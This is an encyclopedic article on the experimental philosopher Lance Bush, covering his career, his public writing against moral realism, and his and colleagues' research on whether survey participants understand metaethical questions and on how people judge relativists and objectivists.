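# Lance Bush: experimental philosopher and critic of moral realism

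## Training, academic posts and the move to public writing

Lance S. Bush is an American researcher in moral psychology and metaethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with what morality is. He has a doctorate in psychology and a master's degree in philosophy. According to his website, most of his research is about whether nonphilosophers are moral realists and what the findings imply for philosophy. Moral realism is roughly the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. Bush argues against it in a Substack newsletter and on a YouTube channel, both under the name Lance Independent.

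### The positions in dispute

Philosophers usually separate metaethics from two more familiar kinds of ethics. Applied ethics deals with particular issues such as abortion or euthanasia, and normative ethics looks for the general principles that make acts right or wrong. Someone doing normative ethics asks why murder is wrong, and might answer that it has bad consequences or that it breaks a rule that binds us regardless of consequences. Someone doing metaethics asks what a speaker means by "murder is wrong" and whether anything could make it true.

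Moral realists hold that there are stance-independent moral facts, which moral antirealists deny. In Clearer Thinking's *Mapping metaethics (with Lance Bush)* (2023), a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg, Bush explained a stance as the values, standards or preferences of some real or hypothetical agent, and he extended the term to the rules in a holy book. If "murder is wrong" is true stance-independently, it stays true whatever any person or group thinks about murder and whatever rules any book contains. Antirealists can reject this and still abhor murder.

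An antirealist can hold that nobody anywhere should commit murder. Bush distinguishes the scope of a moral rule from what makes it true. If a person's own standards condemn murder by everyone, the rule is universal in scope, although its truth depends on that one person's standards. People often confuse the two, as Greenberg did at one point in the interview when he asked whether realists believe in "universally true" moral statements.

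Moral realists disagree about what moral facts are. Naturalists think they are facts of a kind the sciences can study, such as facts about what increases happiness and reduces suffering. On that view, "murder is wrong" would be true because of what murder does to people. Non-naturalists, among whom Bush names Michael Huemer and Russ Shafer-Landau, deny that any natural fact could be the same thing as a moral fact. Their view need not involve God. Bush compares it to arithmetic, where we may consider "two plus two equals four" an objective truth without expecting to find it in nature.

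Antirealism has three standard forms:

- Relativism treats "murder is wrong" as true or false only relative to some standard, much as the truth of "I am Lance" depends on who is speaking.
- Error theory holds that the sentence is an attempt to state a stance-independent fact and is false, because there are no such facts, just as descriptions of unicorns are false.
- Non-cognitivism holds that the sentence is neither true nor false, since it works more like "murder, boo" or "don't murder".

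Bush told Greenberg that he fits none of the three, though he is an antirealist.

All three are, on their face, theories about what people mean when they make moral claims, so psychological evidence is relevant to them. Error theory only works if ordinary speakers are trying to report stance-independent facts. *Anti-Realist Pluralism* (Pölzler and Wright, 2019) reports that many metaethicists agree that people experience morality as a realm of objective truths, and that this gives us some initial reason to think it is one. *Signaling (in)tolerance* (Moss, Montealegre and colleagues, 2025), which Bush co-wrote, describes this view of ordinary people as the dominant assumption in philosophy. If the assumption is wrong, realists lose that initial reason.

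Stance-independent moral facts could exist even if hardly anyone's moral talk referred to them. Bush accepts this, and pointed Greenberg to a paper in which the philosopher Guy Kahane argues that realism need not include any claim about what people mean. Evidence about what people mean therefore bears on who has the burden of proof and on whether error theory describes anyone's moral talk, but it can't settle whether moral facts exist.

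### Why ask nonphilosophers?

Experimental philosophy uses surveys, experiments and other social-science methods to study philosophical questions. In a typical study, researchers give people who have never studied philosophy a thought experiment that philosophers argue about, and record their responses. Bush said in 2023 that the approach had begun about twenty years earlier.

His case for it starts with a complaint about examples. When he asks philosophers which moral claims their theories are about, they offer him sentences like "murder is wrong", with no particular speaker, listener or situation. Bush compares this to the study of violence. A researcher can observe violence by watching one child hit another on a playground or by going to a fight, while the words "one person punching another" only describe the sort of thing to look for. He thinks philosophers who analyse "murder is wrong"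 from the armchair are studying a toy example.

One could answer that philosophers were never trying to describe actual usage. They may want to know what a competent speaker would mean if fully informed and perfectly rational, and they can't learn that by surveying actual speakers. Bush allows for this project, but replies that it is then unclear why its practitioners rely so heavily on claims about what "the person on the street" means, which look like empirical claims and require evidence. His objection seems fair against anyone who does both, though it doesn't apply to a philosopher who makes no claims about ordinary people.

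However, Bush told Greenberg that he didn't think experimental philosophy had caused much progress within philosophy, and that its practitioners and mainstream philosophers no longer seemed to talk to each other much. He also applies the complaint about toy examples to psychologists. Much research in moral psychology, including his own, uses online platforms where people fill in surveys for small payments, and he said he had met almost no participants in person in the preceding few years. He thinks psychologists "jumped the gun" by going straight to theories and experiments. He would prefer that they first collect large amounts of ordinary moral talk, for instance from social media or public speeches, and find out what people are doing with it.

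### From evolutionary psychology to metaethics

According to his May 2024 curriculum vitae (Bush, 2024), Bush earned an associate degree in philosophy from Broward College in Florida in 2006 and bachelor's degrees in philosophy and psychology from Florida Atlantic University in 2011. He then completed an MA in philosophy at Tufts University in 2015 and a PhD in psychology at Cornell University in 2023. His doctoral advisor was the psychologist David Pizarro. The committee also included Laura Niemi, Morten Christiansen and Shaun Nichols, whose work on whether people think of morality as objective goes back to 2004.

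His first research was in evolutionary psychology, which explains features of the mind as products of natural selection. He worked in an evolutionary psychology laboratory at Florida Atlantic in 2007 and 2008, and his first publication, written with J. R. Liddle and T. K. Shackelford in 2011, applied the field to suicide terrorism. By 2016 he had brought this interest to moral philosophy, in a chapter with Tyler Millhouse and David Moss on evolutionary debunking arguments. These arguments are meant to undermine moral beliefs by tracing them to natural selection, which could have favoured the beliefs whether or not they were true.

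According to its abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, the chapter starts from a challenge by Edouard Machery and Ron Mallon. They hold that the evidence supports the evolution of a general capacity for normative thought, or thought about what one should or shouldn't do, but not of a specifically moral one. If they are right, they argue, the prospects for using evolution to debunk morality are bleak.

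Bush and Greenberg illustrated the difference with someone who turns up at a funeral in pyjamas. This is inappropriate, but many people would not call it immoral. Recognising that it is inappropriate requires normative thought, but that doesn't settle whether evolution also gave us a separate faculty for judging things immoral. In 2023 Bush still thought the evidence for such a faculty was weak. By then he had gone well beyond Machery and Mallon, doubting that any principled line divides moral from non-moral concerns.

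Between 2016 and 2020, the talks listed in his CV came to focus mainly on the measurement of people's metaethical views. In June 2016 he spoke in Austin, Texas, on the disagreement paradigm, a survey method that asks whether two people who disagree about a moral claim can both be correct. That September he and Moss presented qualitative studies of metaethical belief in Buffalo. In February 2020 alone he gave two talks and presented a poster with "the mismeasure of metaethics" in their titles. That year Bush and Moss (2020) published the argument in *Misunderstanding Metaethics*, concluding that most participants do not interpret such questions as researchers intend. Bush developed it into a dissertation on the indeterminacy of folk metaethics, *Schrödinger's Categories* (Bush, 2023). He credits much of this to the philosopher Michael Gill, who suggested that people's moral talk may fit realism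 on some occasions, antirealism on others, and sometimes no metaethical position at all.

Bush's second line of research at Cornell was on charity. With Pizarro, Moss, Andres Montealegre and William Jimenez-Leal, he studied whether trying to do the most good with their donations makes people look bad to others. Grants in 2017 and 2018 had links to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways of helping. The interest in reputation carried over into metaethics. Four of the five charity researchers, joined by Lucius Caviola, later ran the experiments on how people judge relativists and objectivists that appeared in *Cognition* in 2025.

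Bush thinks changing disciplines altered his philosophy. He told Clearer Thinking that research on cognitive biases, and on how poorly Western, educated populations represent humanity, served to "curb and modify" his thinking about philosophical issues. This research made him wary of assuming that other people think as he does, an assumption he believes philosophers make constantly.

His memories of philosophy are more mixed. He recalled that when, as a graduate student, he expressed sympathy for the view that there is no phenomenal consciousness (no private "what it is like" quality to experience beyond what the brain does), people reacted with disbelief and sometimes near hostility. They pressed him to admit that he shared their intuition. He now suspects that this kind of social pressure produces some of the agreement among philosophers. This is one person's recollection, and confirming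 his suspicion would require a study of philosophy departments.

### Teaching posts

Bush's first teaching was in philosophy. He assisted on a course at Tufts in 2013. In 2014–15 he was an adjunct instructor at MCPHS University, a health-sciences school in Boston, where he taught healthcare ethics, introductory philosophy and a course on science, technology and values. That same year he was also a research assistant in the Morality Lab at Boston College.

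From 2015 he taught mostly psychology. At Cornell he was a teaching assistant on courses from introductory psychology to the evolution of human behaviour, and in 2018–19 he ran his own first-year writing seminar on psychological perspectives on the nature of morality. In the last year of his doctorate, 2022–23, he was an adjunct instructor in the psychology department at Virginia Tech. His courses there included personality, advanced social psychology, a senior seminar in moral psychology and one course for graduate students.

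His career since then is less clear. Bush lists no teaching after May 2023 in his CV from a year later. Virginia Tech's *Lance Bush*, a staff profile from the university's Honors College, lists him as Instructor in Collaborative Discovery, a post missing from the CV, and includes a critique of scales that measure belief in free will among his recent projects. Plaudit's *Endorsements by Lance Bush*, a profile on a site where researchers recommend papers, lists him as a lecturer in psychology at Cornell. Neither profile is dated. The *Cognition* paper, in its final form by October 2024, also gives Cornell's psychology department as his affiliation, and his newsletter biography from around the same time describes him as a lecturer there, so he was probably teaching at Cornell in late 2024. It is unclear whether he still is, or which of the two posts came first.

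### Lance Independent

The name of the newsletter and the channel, *Lance Independent*, is a pun on "stance-independent". Bush describes the newsletter as a blog about metaethics, metaphilosophy (the study of what philosophy is and how to do it) and moral psychology. He also holds live discussions on TikTok, mostly with people who want to talk about their own philosophical views. Reletter, an index of newsletters, lists 246 issues of the newsletter and a rate of two a week. The latest dated post in its listing, from October 2024, belongs to a series in which Bush collects remarks about metaethics from Twitter and answers them. He introduced it by writing that "Twitter is full of terrible takes on metaethics".

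It is uncertain when he began either project, and he gives no reason on his website for the move. The way podcasts presented him changed over the period. The notes to the January 2023 Greenberg interview introduced him as a PhD student in social psychology. In *Moral Antirealism with Lance Bush*, an Embrace The Void episode from after he had finished the doctorate, the host introduced him first as the person behind the YouTube channel and then gave his degrees.

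Bush has continued his academic work alongside his public work. PhilPeople lists another paper of his on survey methods as forthcoming in the *Review of Philosophy and Psychology*. But his academic and public work cover different subjects. When Greenberg asked in 2023 whether he had tried to put his own metaethical view into the philosophical literature, Bush answered "Not yet". The publications in his 2024 CV are about measurement, evolution and terrorism, with an encyclopedia entry on relativism, and the CV omits his newsletter and channel. His research on ordinary people has therefore been peer reviewed, while his case against realism appears mainly in blog posts and recorded conversations.

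Those conversations have continued, and not only with academics. In October 2025, Craig Biddle released *Discussing Metaethics with Craig Biddle* (Biddle, 2025), a recorded conversation with Bush, whom he billed as a philosopher, about what "good" and "value" mean. Biddle defends Objectivism, the philosophy of the novelist Ayn Rand, which is a much more specific doctrine than the objectivism that psychologists try to measure.

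## Do people understand questions about moral objectivity?

Psychologists who study folk metaethics, or what people without philosophical training think about the nature of morality, most often use the disagreement paradigm. This method tests whether people are objectivists or relativists about morality by asking them about a disagreement. In Beebe and Sackris's (2016) version, from *Moral objectivism across the lifespan*, participants first say how far they agree with a claim, such as that it is wrong to hit someone just because you feel like it. They then imagine someone who disagrees, and say whether both people could be correct or at least one must be mistaken.

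Researchers count the answer "at least one must be mistaken" as objectivist and "both could be correct" as relativist. A relativist thinks "abortion is wrong" and "abortion is not wrong" can both be true, each relative to a different person's or culture's standards. An objectivist thinks moral truth doesn't depend on anyone's standards, so one of the two claims has to be false.

Only a small minority of participants give the same answer on every issue. Many say that both sides could be correct about abortion but not about racial discrimination. Several researchers have concluded that ordinary people are metaethical pluralists, meaning they are objectivists about some moral issues and relativists about others.

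Bush and Moss don't dispute this pattern, but they doubt that it reveals anyone's metaethics. As part of their case that most participants misread the question, they point out that students often fail to grasp these distinctions after weeks of classes, while survey participants get a paragraph or less. Moss (2017), in *Experimental Philosophy, Folk Metaethics and Qualitative Methods*, also cites a survey in which 14.8% of professional philosophers said they weren't familiar enough with one metaethical dispute to answer a question about it.

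People can also read the questions in more ordinary ways. Suppose a hand gesture is insulting in one country and means nothing in another. Someone who believes needless insults are wrong everywhere will say the gesture is wrong in the first country and fine in the second. That person is applying one universal rule to two situations, even though the answer sounds like relativism.

### What participants thought the disagreement was about

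Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, foresaw part of the problem. They asked participants to explain why the other person disagreed with them and excluded anyone who didn't see it as a genuine moral disagreement, which removed only 7 of 102 responses.

Bush and Moss re-examined the 100 of these explanations that were available to them. To count as correct, an explanation only had to attribute the disagreement to a difference in moral attitudes, as in "the other person may have different values than I do". By Bush's count, about 41% were correct, 44% showed an unintended reading, and 15% were unclear. People who misread the question often supposed that the other person had special circumstances in mind. One participant thought that someone who saw nothing wrong with robbing a bank probably knew of a case with "extreme circumstances". If the two people are thinking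 of different cases, both could be correct without any relativism.

The unclear cases can't explain the difference between 7% and 44%, so Bush and the original researchers must have judged many of the same sentences differently. The percentages come from Bush alone, and he had a hypothesis to defend. I would want coders with no stake in the question to repeat the coding before I relied on the exact figure.

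It is also hard to tell from a short comment what someone understood. Moss argues that comments can sometimes expose a misunderstanding but can rarely rule one out. A participant who writes that stealing is always wrong may be expressing a moral conviction and have no view about what makes it true. If Moss is right, even the 41% may include people who missed the metaethical question. But a comment that seems to show a misunderstanding may also come from someone who understood the question and guessed, charitably, that the other person was imagining an emergency.

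Stronger evidence comes from questions that aren't about morality. The philosopher James Beebe, in *The Empirical Study of Folk Metaethics* (2015), put the disagreement question to US participants about factual claims, including some that nobody could check. The share who said that both people could be correct varied widely:

| Claim in dispute | "Both could be correct" |
|---|---|
| Exercise helps people lose weight | 75% |
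| Humans are the main cause of global warming | 61% |
| Julius Caesar drank wine on his 21st birthday | 45% |
| The number of stars in the universe is even | 44% |
| New York City is further north than Los Angeles | 8% |

Caesar either drank wine that day or he didn't. Taken literally, the answers would make nearly half of the participants relativists about a historical event. Later surveys found similar shares in China (53%), Poland (48%) and Ecuador (53%). Many participants much more likely meant that either person might be right, since nobody knows. That is a sensible claim about our knowledge of what Caesar did, not about whether there is a fact.

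Bush and Moss find support for this in a 2004 study of children by Wainryb and colleagues. The children heard about disagreements over facts they had no way of knowing, such as why a dog hadn't eaten its food. Among those asked why both sides could be right, 28% of five-year-olds, 41% of seven-year-olds and 66% of nine-year-olds appealed to uncertainty. One child explained that "there's no way to know for sure".

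The same reading could explain why answers about morality follow perceived agreement so closely. Goodwin and Darley found a correlation of 0.84 between objectivist answers and perceived consensus, and later shifted the answers by manipulating that perception. If participants often take "both could be correct" to mean "reasonable people disagree about this", they should choose it more when they perceive less consensus. Ayars and Nichols instead propose that people treat consensus as evidence that a question has an objective answer. Bush and Moss think their own explanation fits better with how participants explained their answers and with the answers about Caesar.

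However, the Caesar result doesn't show how many answers about abortion express uncertainty, because people can be quite certain about abortion and still say that both sides could be correct. The answers also follow a pattern. Beebe and Sackris found that participants attributed significantly more objectivity to ethical statements than to statements of taste, and almost as much as to statements of physical fact. Bush and Moss suggest that people who can't separate the philosophers' questions may still be able to say that some moral issues are more like whether the earth is flat and others more like whether chocolate is tasty. Researchers could learn from such answers without treating them as endorsements of a metaethical theory.

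### Do other questions work better?

Goodwin and Darley also asked participants to classify moral statements as true, false, or an opinion or attitude, and counted the first two answers as objectivist. Beebe objects that these options mix moral judgments with metaethical ones. Someone may call "cheating is wrong" true simply to agree with it, which a relativist could also do.

Other researchers ask people how far they agree with general statements about morality. Bush and Moss found that all eight items in a questionnaire by Yilmaz and Bahçekapili were ambiguous or off the subject. For instance, the statement that what is moral "varies on the basis of context and society" might mean that moral truth varies, or that different societies have different moral beliefs, which hardly any objectivist would deny.

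Some newer scales have better wording. In *Folk Moral Objectivism and Its Measurement*, Zijlstra (2019) developed one with twenty items covering five ethical views, and reported that its subscales were reliable. When Bush and Moss asked people to explain their answers to items from this scale, they again found that few had interpreted them metaethically. One person agreed that there can be many equally correct answers to moral questions because "sometimes there are extenuating circumstances". Bush and Moss give no percentages for these scales, so this part of their case is hard to assess. But they are right that if people misread a question in the same way each time, their answers will be consistent and the study will replicate without showing what they think about moral truth.

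In 2017, Fisher and colleagues asked participants directly, on a seven-point scale, whether a question about what should be allowed has an objectively true answer. They meant an answer established by facts independent of any particular person's judgment. To see whether people use "objective" this way, Bush and Moss recruited 57 US adults through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and asked them to explain in their own words what it means to say that moral truth is objective.

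Bush initially judged that 7 of the 57 people had given the intended meaning. After Moss coded the answers independently and the two discussed their disagreements, Bush counted 3 and Moss counted none. Bush classed 45 answers as unintended and 9 as unclear, while Moss classed 44 as unintended and 13 as unclear. In 23 cases, or about 40%, people described something closer to relativism. One person called morality objective because "everyone has different views" about it. Others took "objective" to mean unbiased, which is a legitimate use of the word but not the one researchers intended.

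This was a small sample from one country, and the critics coded the answers themselves, using a demanding standard. They had doubts about the answer "it means it's a fact, not an opinion", because relativists can believe in moral facts too. More lenient coders would probably have passed more people. Someone who can't define a word may still be able to use it, and participants had to define a slightly different phrase from the one in Fisher and colleagues' question. Still, these limitations don't easily explain why 23 people gave roughly the opposite meaning, and a survey that relied on the word would misclassify anyone who answered with that meaning in mind.

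If different measures of moral objectivism captured the same belief, people's scores on them should agree. Uttich, Tsai and Lombrozo compared two such measures in *Exploring Metaethical Commitments* and found only a weak association. Similar questions arise about surveys of whether people think aesthetic judgments can be correct, which Andow (2022) traces to a 2012 study by Cova and Pain. In 2021, Moss and Bush wrote about the difficulties of measuring beliefs about aesthetic objectivity.

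### Teaching people the distinctions first

Better surveys might solve the problem. In 2019, shortly before Bush and Moss published their critique, Pölzler and Wright had made the most thorough attempt at a better survey. They first explained to participants how a moral judgment differs from a claim about the nature of morality, then tested whether participants had understood. They also offered more answers than earlier researchers had, with separate options for realism, God's commands, cultural relativism, individual subjectivism, error theory and non-cognitivism.

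Participants chose between these positions by picking a theory, a metaphor for moral facts (such as discoveries or cultural inventions) and the domain most like morality (such as science or personal taste). They also judged disagreements. Anyone who said that only one of two people from the same culture was right then judged a case with people from different cultures and, if necessary, one where God had given the two people different commands. This let the researchers distinguish realists from people who think culture determines who is right.

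Pölzler and Wright recruited 172 people and excluded 55 for reasons such as failing attention checks, rushing or copying explanations from Wikipedia. The remaining 117 gave antirealist answers to 77% of questions about morality in general and almost 90% of questions about particular moral claims. Cultural relativism and individual subjectivism were the most popular positions. Many participants thought moral truth depends both on their own beliefs and on their culture's, a combination Pölzler and Wright call "anti-realist pluralism".

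This is a serious answer to the charge that participants misread the questions. Of the 117, 97% correctly said on their first attempt how normative and metaethical sentences differ. In a separate study, Pölzler and Wright found that people mostly gave realist answers about scientific statements and antirealist answers about conventions and preferences, so participants don't seem to call everything relative. Pölzler and colleagues (2022) cite Bush and Moss on the validity of earlier measures, and their new surveys again found no dominant belief in moral objectivity.

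But some participants still struggled. When asked to sort 14 sentences into normative and metaethical ones, 69% of the online participants got all of them right at first, compared with only 35% of the students. The answer options also favoured antirealism, since four of the six theories participants could pick were antirealist. Random choices would have been antirealist about 67% of the time, and the actual figure was 68%. Participants weren't choosing at random, as some theories were far more popular than others, but the 68% majority is weak evidence that people reject realism. The disagreement task, in which 86% of answers were antirealist, provides better evidence.

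The same people also changed positions from task to task. Individual subjectivism attracted 7% when participants chose a theory and 47% when they judged a disagreement. Non-cognitivism fell from 30% when they chose a theory to 3% when they compared morality with other domains. Wording might sway people with settled views a little, but these changes are large. I think the study is much better evidence that its participants weren't realists than of which kind of antirealists they were.

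Bush and Moss's more basic worry about training is that if researchers have to teach people metaethics before they can answer, the results may show what people would think if they began to study philosophy, not what they already think. They also doubt that a short survey is enough to teach metaethics. Training people may make them unrepresentative, but without it they may misread the questions. I think the results can still have some value after training, because explaining a question can help someone express a view they already had. But the answers alone can't show whether that happened or whether the person made up a view on the spot.

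### Do people have a position at all?

In the 2020 paper, Bush and Moss mainly claimed that existing surveys don't measure metaethical beliefs. They said they were sympathetic to pluralism and objected only that the evidence didn't support it. Bush went further in his 2023 dissertation, *Schrödinger's Categories*, which is about what he calls the indeterminacy of folk metaethics, the hypothesis that ordinary moral thought and speech mostly involve no particular metaethical position. The full text is behind a paywall, but he explained the idea to Clearer Thinking in January 2023.

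Bush called Gill a "massive influence". Much mid-20th-century metaethics assumed that ordinary moral talk is uniform and determinate enough to prove one side right. Gill (2009) questioned that assumption in *Indeterminacy and variability in meta-ethics*. As Bush tells it, philosophers would start with examples that suited their theory and then explain away the rest. A non-cognitivist might start with someone who says "that's wrong" to make another person stop, and a realist with someone who seems to be reporting a fact. If moral talk is as mixed as Gill suggests, both may be right about their own examples.

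Bush rejects both uniformity and determinacy. Pluralists reject only uniformity, since they think people do take positions, but different ones on different issues. Bush suspects that answers vary because researchers ask people to choose among theories that play no part in their moral thinking.

He illustrates this with two friends planning a barbecue. Alex thinks it might rain at the weekend, and Sam replies that it will either rain or not, so they should take the chance. Physicists disagree about how to interpret quantum mechanics, and on one interpretation it might rain in some worlds and not in others. It would be absurd to ask which interpretation Alex and Sam had in mind. Bush thinks it may be just as misguided to ask whether someone who says "murder is wrong" is referring to a stance-independent fact.

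The analogy shows that people can speak meaningfully about a subject without a theory of what ultimately makes their claims true. Neither the analogy nor the evidence of misreading shows that people speak about morality this way. If nobody understands the surveys, we can't learn anything from them about folk metaethics, including whether there is any. People follow rules of grammar that they couldn't state, and would do badly in a survey about them. They could likewise be committed to objective moral facts without understanding the word "objective". Bush denies that people have even an implicit commitment, and to support this he needs evidence about how they reason and argue as well as evidence that they misread questionnaires.

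Morality also differs from the weather in that a metaethical view could affect how people argue, whereas barbecue plans don't depend on quantum mechanics. A relativist might accept that a stranger with different standards is not mistaken, while an objectivist would not. In *Part I* (2025), a blog post that responds to Bush, Stowell looks for metaethical commitments in moral protest. He asks whether people who say that Israeli forces were wrong to kill Hind Rajab, a Palestinian girl, and her family see themselves as expressing a preference, like a taste in food, or as claiming something true about how things are. He leaves open that they might be doing something else, or different things in different contexts.

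I expect that most protesters would reject the comparison with food. But this wouldn't make them objectivists, because cultural relativists also think that moral claims can be true and are more than one person's preference. Moss made a related point in 2017, that people who tell someone "you're wrong" may be speaking as objectivists, speaking as relativists to a member of their own community, or just trying to change someone's behaviour. They may also have no commitment to any of these. Ordinary talk could therefore fit several theories equally well. Bush would predict this, but we would also see it if people had commitments that rarely came up.

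The swings in Pölzler and Wright's results seem to me the best evidence for indeterminacy among these studies, although confusion about the tasks could also produce them. Pölzler and Wright accept that they haven't fully ruled out that participants lack determinate intuitions. Fixed-choice surveys are badly suited to settling this, because anyone who picks an option is counted as holding some view. Moss proposes long interviews instead, in which the researcher can ask what someone means by "mistaken" or "true" and follow up on the answer. It would support Bush if people clearly understood the question and still had no stable answer, and count against him if they settled on one and stuck to it in cases they hadn't yet discussed. Interviewers can also give people ideas they didn't already have, so Moss wants them to avoid philosophical cross-examination that might change a person's mind.

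However, Bush, Moss and colleagues later used the disagreement question, with the same wording, as a prompt to study what people think of someone who gives one answer or the other.

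## How people judge relativists and objectivists

Answering the disagreement question gives listeners an impression of the speaker's character, even if the speaker has no theory of moral truth. Moss and colleagues propose that people who call a moral issue relative signal that they will tolerate disagreement about it, while people who call it objective signal that they won't. Bush, the third of the paper's five authors, contributed to the conceptualisation, investigation and editing. Moss and Montealegre wrote the first draft, and Montealegre did the statistical analysis.

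The hypothesis addresses the puzzle of why people make metaethical judgments. Calling things right or wrong helps people coordinate and hold each other to rules, but it is less clear what they gain by also treating these judgments as objectively true. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in 2018 that seeing moral norms as objective supports cooperation, because it leads us to hold others to the norms we follow ourselves. If he is right, it is odd that the same people treat some moral issues as objective and others as relative.

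Moss and colleagues think the answers vary because their social effects vary. Someone who condemns racial discrimination wants reliable allies, and may doubt an ally who adds that racists can be correct by their own standards. A similar remark could keep the peace in an argument with a neighbour about premarital sex. This might also explain why people give more objectivist answers when they perceive a consensus, since someone in the majority has many allies to impress and few opponents to offend. People needn't be calculating these effects. Their answers could be sincere, since holding a tolerant view may be easier than faking one.

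### Does relativism keep a conversation going?

Jennifer Cole Wright, the psychologist who ran the training study with Pölzler, had already proposed a social role for metaethical judgments. On her account, treating an issue as objective makes it non-negotiable, so promoting the opposing view becomes unacceptable and others may censor it. Treating the issue as relative leaves room for "open and respectful dialogue and debate". Wright (2015) also argued in *Meta-ethical pluralism* that pluralism helps explain how moral communities become cohesive and why this can be dangerous.

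Moss and colleagues doubt that relativism encourages dialogue. If each person's claim is true by that person's own standards, there may be nothing left to debate, although philosophers dispute whether relativism has this consequence. They suggest that a relativist remark can convey tolerance because it ends the discussion, as when someone stops an argument about food by saying taste is subjective. They also object that a benefit to society wouldn't explain why individuals give one answer rather than another, but concern for their own reputation would.

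The accounts may be compatible, since people might talk more freely with someone they expect to tolerate disagreement. Moss and colleagues accept this, and they didn't design their experiments to decide between the two. To do so, researchers would have to give people the chance to continue a discussion after a relativist remark and see whether they did.

There was already good evidence that objectivists tend to be less tolerant. Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism*, count this among the field's stably replicated findings and argue that intolerance and objectivism each increase the other. But no earlier study had shown that other people notice this link, which they must do for objectivism to work as a signal.

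### Judging a stranger by one answer

In Study 1, 210 US participants from Mechanical Turk read about "John", who had supposedly answered the disagreement question in an earlier survey. In the version 102 of them read, John said there can be at most one correct answer, while in the version the other 108 read, he said each person can be correct according to their own moral standards. Participants then rated John's character and how much they would like someone like him as a co-worker, neighbour, roommate, friend or romantic partner.

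Participants rated the relativist John as more tolerant, more empathic, better in moral character and more desirable as a social partner than the objectivist. They also thought he was less conservative and less religious. Judging from the test statistics, the gap was about 1.8 standard deviations for tolerance and 0.9 for moral character, which are large effects for a single sentence about a stranger. Moss and colleagues had expected the objectivist to seem more morally serious, but found no significant difference.

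In Study 2, another 200 people judged both a relativist and an objectivist on the same page. The relativist's advantages appeared again. This time participants rated the objectivist as more morally serious, though the gap was much smaller than the one for tolerance. They also expected the objectivist to be more likely to think badly of someone who disagreed. The difference in seriousness may have appeared because the design was more sensitive, with four questions about seriousness instead of two. But participants may also have guessed what the researchers expected from seeing the two answers side by side.

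Objectivists did not gain a better reputation in these two studies, even when participants thought they took morality more seriously. One might expect otherwise if Stanford is right that objectivism supports cooperation. Pölzler and Wright describe experiments in which people primed with objectivism cheated less in a lottery and were more likely to donate to charity than people primed with subjectivism. Experiments that try to change people's metaethical intuitions may not replicate well, but if these effects are real, participants may be giving objectivists low ratings even though objectivists would behave rather well.

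The samples may also have favoured relativists. Moss and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which about 40% of Mechanical Turk workers identified as agnostic or atheist, compared with 10% of the US population, and religious people tend to be more objectivist. They warn against treating the ratings as an estimate of how the whole population sees relativists.

### When the stranger is on your side

John's answer was about morality in general, so participants couldn't tell whether he shared their moral views. For Study 3, Moss and colleagues wrote 44 statements about specific moral issues, ranging from minor to severe, and recruited 440 people. Each person gave an opinion on four issues and then judged 16 supposed respondents, four on each issue: an objectivist and a relativist who agreed with them, and one of each who disagreed. This produced 7,040 ratings of nearly every trait.

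| Trait | Who scored higher among people who agreed with the participant | Who scored higher among people who disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Moral character | Objectivists | Relativists |
| Desirability as a social partner | No significant difference | Relativists |
| Empathy | Relativists | Relativists, by more |
| Tolerance | Relativists | Relativists |
| Moral seriousness | Objectivists, by more | Objectivists |
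| Likelihood of reproaching those who disagree | Objectivists | Objectivists |

Moss and colleagues expected the relativists' advantage in moral character to shrink or disappear among allies, but it reversed. The objectivists' advantage was largest on father-daughter incest, racial discrimination and opening fire on a crowd, and it grew with the strength of participants' own opinions. So people seem to welcome tolerance from opponents but want commitment from allies on issues they care about, although the researchers only noticed the pattern across issues after seeing the results.

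They had also expected the gap in perceived tolerance to shrink among allies, but it didn't. This does little damage to their main idea. If an objectivist answer makes someone look intolerant to both allies and opponents, the signal is reliable, and listeners differ in whether they like it.

To check whether participants simply preferred people who shared their metaethical view, Moss and colleagues grouped participants by their own answers. When judging someone who disagreed with them morally, even objectivist participants thought relativists had better characters. When judging someone who agreed with them, objectivist participants rated other objectivists much higher than relativists, while relativist participants favoured relativists only slightly. A preference for one's own view therefore can't explain the ratings of people who disagreed, but it may account for much of the reversal among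 those who agreed.

### Do people change their answers to look good?

Study 4 tested whether people know which answers will please those who agree with them about a moral issue and which will please those who disagree. Moss and colleagues gave each of 352 US participants from Prolific, another survey site, one of twelve moral issues and asked them to answer the disagreement question honestly. Participants then answered it twice more, first as if they wanted to look good to someone who agreed with them about the issue, and then to someone who disagreed.

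Participants gave more relativist answers for people who disagreed with them than for people who agreed, and their honest answers fell in between. Nearly three quarters of the difference came from more objectivist answers for people who agreed, and the rest from a small shift toward relativism for people who disagreed. When asked what mattered more for looking good, 67% chose appearing tolerant over appearing committed if the other person disagreed with them, compared with 21% if the other person agreed.

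Participants' answers seem to have depended on more than their guess at the other person's view. They were somewhat more likely to expect relativism from opponents (53%) than from allies (41%), but those who expected an objectivist still gave more relativist answers to opponents than to allies. Those who expected a relativist mostly gave relativist answers to both, perhaps because they thought a relativist would dislike objectivism even in an ally.

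Because the researchers told participants to try to look good, Study 4 can't show that people normally answer with their reputation in mind. Study 5 tested whether they do, with 1,094 people. Everyone gave an opinion on a moral issue and evaluated a supposed earlier participant. The researchers then told some people that a future participant who agreed with them would evaluate their answers in the same way, and told others that the evaluator would disagree with them. They told a control group nothing about an evaluator. Everyone then answered the disagreement question.

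The expected evaluation had no detectable effect. People who expected an opponent were no more relativist than people who expected an ally, and neither group differed significantly from the controls. Suspicion does not seem to explain this result, since 93% of participants said they had found nothing strange about the study.

Moss and colleagues suspect that the stakes were too low, since participants were anonymous and would never meet the evaluator. Participants also knew that the researchers would see their answers, and may not have wanted to look as if they were managing their reputations. Or people may respond to what most of those around them think, rather than to one particular listener. These explanations are plausible, but Study 5 was the largest study and the only direct test of whether reputation affects the answers people ordinarily give. There is good evidence that people's answers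 affect their reputations and that people know this, but not yet that this is why they give those answers. Moss and colleagues accept that their broader theory would fail if reputation made no difference. They suggest repeating the test with people who actually interact.

### Using a question they had criticised

All five studies use the wording of the disagreement paradigm, which Bush and Moss had argued most participants misread. The paper's defence is that this problem matters less when researchers use the answers as a prompt, because they are studying how people react to someone who makes a typical relativist or objectivist statement rather than what those people themselves believe about moral truth. John's answer can damage his reputation even if nobody who hears it understands it as a philosopher would.

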